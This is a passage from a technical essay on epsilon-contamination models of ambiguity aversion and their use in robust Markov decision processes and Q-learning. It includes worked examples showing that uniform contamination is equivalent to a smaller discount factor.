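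To get Ellsberg's pattern, every contaminating distribution has to give red its known probability of one third. A bet on red is then worth $33.33 and a bet on black $26.67, while "red or yellow" is worth $60 and "black or yellow" $66.67. Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey built such known probabilities into the model in 1999.

Economists took up the contamination class because it is easy to compute with. In 1994 Larry Epstein and Tan Wang studied asset prices when investors have sets of priors, with contamination as one example, and found that there can be a range of possible equilibrium prices. *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) lists other uses in job search, portfolio choice, learning and voting. In job search, a worker who fears that the assumed distribution of wage offers is wrong finds waiting for another offer less attractive, and so accepts a lower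 wage.

Their own contribution, published in 2006, is a set of conditions on a person's preferences that hold exactly when the person follows the cautious rule. Five of the conditions come from David Schmeidler's theory of Choquet expected utility. The most important of these restricts an axiom called independence, under which mixing two acts with the same third act never reverses a preference between them. A cautious person can violate the full axiom with tickets A and B, because mixing A with B removes the uncertainty, while mixing B with itself changes nothing. Schmeidler requires independence only for acts that are good and bad in the same circumstances, because such acts can't hedge one another.

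Nishimura and Ozaki add two conditions, which both refer to a particular ε. One is that no act is better than a lottery that gives the act's best outcome with probability 1 − ε and its worst with probability ε. For the contract with ε = 0.1, that lottery is worth 7. The other concerns the value y that solves

value of the act = (1 − ε)y + ε × worst outcome.

For the contract, solving 2.5 = 0.9y − 2 gives y = 5, the base average. The condition requires these y values to behave like ordinary averages, so that a half-and-half mixture of two acts has the average of their two y values. The base distribution then follows from an older theorem by Anscombe and Aumann. At ε = 0 the conditions reduce to Anscombe and Aumann's own, which yield ordinary expected utility.

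The theorem makes the rule testable, since an observer can check whether a person's choices satisfy the theorem's conditions. It is less useful for defending the rule, because someone who doubts that the worst outcome deserves a fixed weight of ε will also doubt the conditions that contain ε.

### Objections

Like the lower expectation, the cautious rule depends on which outcomes are listed as possible. Adding the earlier fourth class, with its payoff of −1000, lowers the ε at which the contract loses its lead over the sure payment from 0.08 to 0.002. Defenders of the rule can reply that if a loss of 1000 is a serious possibility, the base distribution should have given it some probability, and the decision ought to change. Otherwise, they can argue, the contamination should exclude that loss.

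A catastrophe that no act can avoid has the opposite effect. Suppose the fourth class costs 1000 whichever act the person chooses. With ε = 0.1 the contract is worth 4.5 − 100 = −95.5 and the sure payment 2.7 − 100 = −97.3, so the cautious rule chooses the contract. It does so for every ε below 1, because the worst-outcome term is the same for both acts and cancels. The unavoidable loss therefore makes the rule choose as if ε were 0.

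Another complaint is that the rule refuses good bets. A person following it would decline ticket A at a price of 4.5, because its lower expectation is 4, and later decline ticket B at the same price. Together the tickets cost 9 and pay 10 for certain. Applying the rule to whole plans would avoid this, because it would accept the two tickets as a package, but people would then have to foresee the offers they will get. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes ambiguity aversion as a violation of key rationality axioms. It also describes the aversion as common in the real world, but that does not answer the complaint.

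Dilation can also make people reverse their plans when evidence arrives. With the two contaminated coins, a cautious person would pay 0.43 for the ticket on the first toss but refuse that price after learning the result of the second. The ticket's lower expectation is 0.45 at the start, so someone who foresees the reversal would pay up to 0.02 to avoid learning that result.

One reply is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it, which works if the person can resist the later temptation to change it. Another is to choose a class that can't produce reversals, by separately contaminating the distribution of the second toss and the distribution of the first toss given the second. Economists call such a class rectangular. The first toss then has a lower probability of 0.41 from the beginning, and the person never values the ticket above 0.43. The drawback is that the person has to be more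 cautious at the start.

### Worst cases and bad tails

The cautious rule protects against wrong probabilities but otherwise averages losses in the ordinary way. Many people also dislike large losses even when they know the probabilities. A common measure for this is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst share τ of the outcomes. For the contract with τ = 0.9, we drop the best tenth of the probability and average the rest, which gives (0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 20)/0.9 = 4.44.

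CVaR is also a worst case over a set of distributions, which contains every distribution that gives no event more than 1/τ times its base probability. With τ = 1 − ε, these are the same distributions that earlier represented the clean data behind a contaminated sample. They give zero probability to any event that has zero probability under the base distribution, so the fourth class, with its payoff of −1000, leaves the 4.44 unchanged. CVaR is steadier, but it doesn't protect against a possible outcome that the base distribution wrongly gives zero probability.

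*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* combines the two kinds of caution. Given a credal set for a new case, it finds the average amount by which each prediction's loss exceeds a threshold v, in the worst case over the set, and chooses the prediction that makes this amount smallest. The rule minimizes CVaR if the set contains only one distribution, reduces to the cautious rule if τ = 1, and becomes Wald's minimax rule if the set contains all distributions.

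This makes predictions less confident. Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is log loss, and v is 0.5. The best prediction is (0.61, 0.39). At that prediction, the loss for the first class equals v, so more confidence in that class would not help and would increase the loss if the second class occurred.

This method offers a way to count the relevant training cases for a neural network, a problem left open earlier, although its credal sets are not contamination classes. It weights each training case by its similarity to the new one in the network's internal representation and sums the weights. The size of the credal set, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is inversely proportional to this sum, which could also serve as n in the rule ε = s/(n + s). In experiments with classification, shifted data and reinforcement learning, the method avoided catastrophic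 decisions with little loss in average performance.

### Sequences of actions

Many decisions come in sequences, where each action affects the next situation. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step a decision-maker in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount γ is below 1. The value V(s) of a state is the best average total from there on, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

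V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states.

The transition probabilities often come from a simulator or a small sample. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, put a contamination class around each of them and write R for its ε. The next state then follows p with probability 1 − R and can otherwise be anything. Applying the formula for lower expectations to V gives the robust Bellman equation

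V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′) + γR min V ],

where min V is the value of the worst state.

This step-by-step calculation is valid because of rectangularity again: the contamination can differ for every state and action. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026) describes this as a game against an adversary who sees the chosen action before choosing the transition probabilities. Without structure like this, the problem can be intractable. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that, for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard.

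Wang and Zou's algorithm learns the solution without knowing p. It is a version of Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting well afterward. After each observed move from s to s′, the algorithm makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ(1 − R)V(s′) + γR min V ],

where α is a small step size and V(s′) is the largest Q value in state s′. One observed next state is enough because the formula is linear in p, so the errors from single observations average out. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table has 10,000 entries, while a table of all transition probabilities would have ten million. Wang and Zou prove that the algorithm converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor.

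Linearity gives the contamination model an advantage over other neighborhoods. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that total-variation and optimal-transport sets need more samples by a further factor, because a single observation gives a biased estimate of their worst case. The total-variation set with the same R contains the contamination class, so its worst case is at least as bad, although Wang and Zou call it less conservative than theirs.

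### A smaller discount in disguise

The last term of the robust equation, γR min V, is the same for every state and every action. It therefore can't affect which action is best. To make this precise, write β = γ(1 − R) and let W be the solution of the ordinary Bellman equation with discount β,

W(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a)W(s′) ].

Now try V = W + c for a constant c. The robust equation becomes

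W(s) + c = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a)W(s′) ] + βc + γR(min W + c).

The maximum equals W(s), so the equation holds if c = βc + γR(min W + c). Since β + γR = γ, the solution is c = γR min W/(1 − γ). The robust equation has only one solution, so that solution is W + c. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so the best robust policy is the best ordinary policy for the discount γ(1 − R).

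With γ = 0.95 and R = 0.1, the new discount is 0.855. The usual measure of how far ahead a decision-maker looks, 1/(1 − γ), falls from 20 steps to about 7, and with R = 0.1 it stays below 10 however close γ is to 1. Suppose the choice is between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 15 in five steps. The later reward is worth 11.6 at a discount of 0.95 but 6.9 at 0.855, so the better choice changes from the later reward to the immediate one. An R of 0.03 is enough to cause this change.

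*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves this result and takes it as a sign of the model's "limited applicability". (The constant in its proof is missing a factor of γR, but the omission does not affect the policy.) The criticism is fair, because hurrying is often a poor response to danger. Suppose a walker can reach a goal worth 100 in four steps along a cliff edge or in six steps inland, and a fall ends the walk with no reward. Under arbitrary contamination with R = 0.1, the cliff path is worth 53 and the inland path 39. The robust policy takes the cliff path because the model treats a fall as equally likely at every step on either path, so the shorter walk is less likely to end in one.

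In Wang and Zou's experiments, robust Q-learning earned much higher rewards than ordinary Q-learning after training on an inaccurate model. By this result, ordinary Q-learning with the discount γ(1 − R) would converge to the same policy, so an advantage over Q-learning with the original discount may show only that a smaller discount helped. The informative comparison is with ordinary Q-learning at the smaller discount.

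In *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) use this equivalence to explain why a smaller discount factor can help when learning from a fixed data set, as practitioners had found. They interpret the smaller factor as planning for the worst case over contaminated models. They also derive a rule for how much to reduce it, in which ε shrinks roughly like 1/√N for N observed transitions. Quadrupling the data should therefore halve ε, apart from logarithmic factors. On standard benchmarks, they found that the discount factor mattered on small data sets when combined with other cautious methods, and on large ones when used in place of those methods.

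The equivalence holds only for the best policy. For any other policy, the constant c depends on that policy's own worst state, so the robust ranking of two suboptimal policies can differ from their ranking under the smaller discount. This matters for programs that search a restricted family of policies, as most methods based on neural networks do. The two rankings agree if rewards can't be negative and there is a "fail state" with value 0, the case studied in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024). The paper also adds constraints, such as a limit on total damage, and notes that the original discount should still apply to the constraints and to testing. The smaller discount reflects doubt about the transitions, not a change in the person's goals.

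### Escaping the equivalence

The proof requires that R be the same for all states and actions, and that the contamination can reach the worst state from anywhere. If either condition is dropped, the contamination model can lead to different actions than a model without contamination.

If R depends on n, the number of times an action has been tried, the worst-case term no longer cancels. Suppose two actions both lead to an average future value of 100 under the base model, and the worst state is worth 0. One action has been tried 1,000 times and the other 10 times. With R = 1/(n + 1) and γ = 0.95, the first is worth 94.9 and the second 86.4. A single discount factor could not lower the value of the less-tried action relative to the other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) interprets uncertainty sets similarly, as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data.

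The other solution is to limit which states the contamination can move the decision-maker to. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes "adjacent" contamination, which allows only moves to neighboring states. In the cliff example, a slip on the edge is still fatal, but suppose a slip inland only leaves the walker standing still. The inland path is then worth 71 and the cliff path is still worth 53, so the walker chooses the inland path.

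Replacing contamination with another neighborhood of a single size does not by itself solve the problem. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses a formula for sets based on ℓp distances in which the worst case subtracts the same amount from the value of every state and action. By the argument above, the best robust policy is then the ordinary best policy. The formula assumes that the worst case never needs to push a probability below zero. Where that assumption fails, the amount subtracted varies, and caution can affect the choice of policy.

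That paper and *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* drop the discount and maximize the average reward per step. Contamination still has the effect of a discount, because in the worst case each step has a probability R of sending the decision-maker back to the worst state, so the decision-maker rarely reaches rewards more than about 1/R steps away. In the proof, as γ approaches 1, the best policy becomes that of an ordinary problem with discount 1 − R, and the guaranteed average reward is R × min W.

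Researchers still use the single-level version. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defends it as suitable for random perturbations, attacks and outliers, and as simple enough to make the mathematics tractable. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses it because the exact form of the uncertainty is rarely known. Convenience is a legitimate reason, but changing the discount is even easier for someone who wants only the best policy.

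Some recent work applies contamination to the data from which a program learns, and using the smaller discount does not correct for it. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) allows a share of the observed rewards and a share of the observed next states to be arbitrary, with a separate ε for each. The goal is to find the best policy for the true process despite the corrupted data.

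*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves that no method can avoid an error of order √ε when rewards are contaminated. For example, one slot machine might always pay 0 while another pays 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, averaging 0.1. If 1% of the records can be arbitrary, false 10s in the first machine's records and false 0s in the second's can make the two sets statistically identical. The player then cannot tell which machine they have from any amount of data, even though, with a discount factor of 0.95, playing the first forever is worth 0 and playing the second forever is worth 2.
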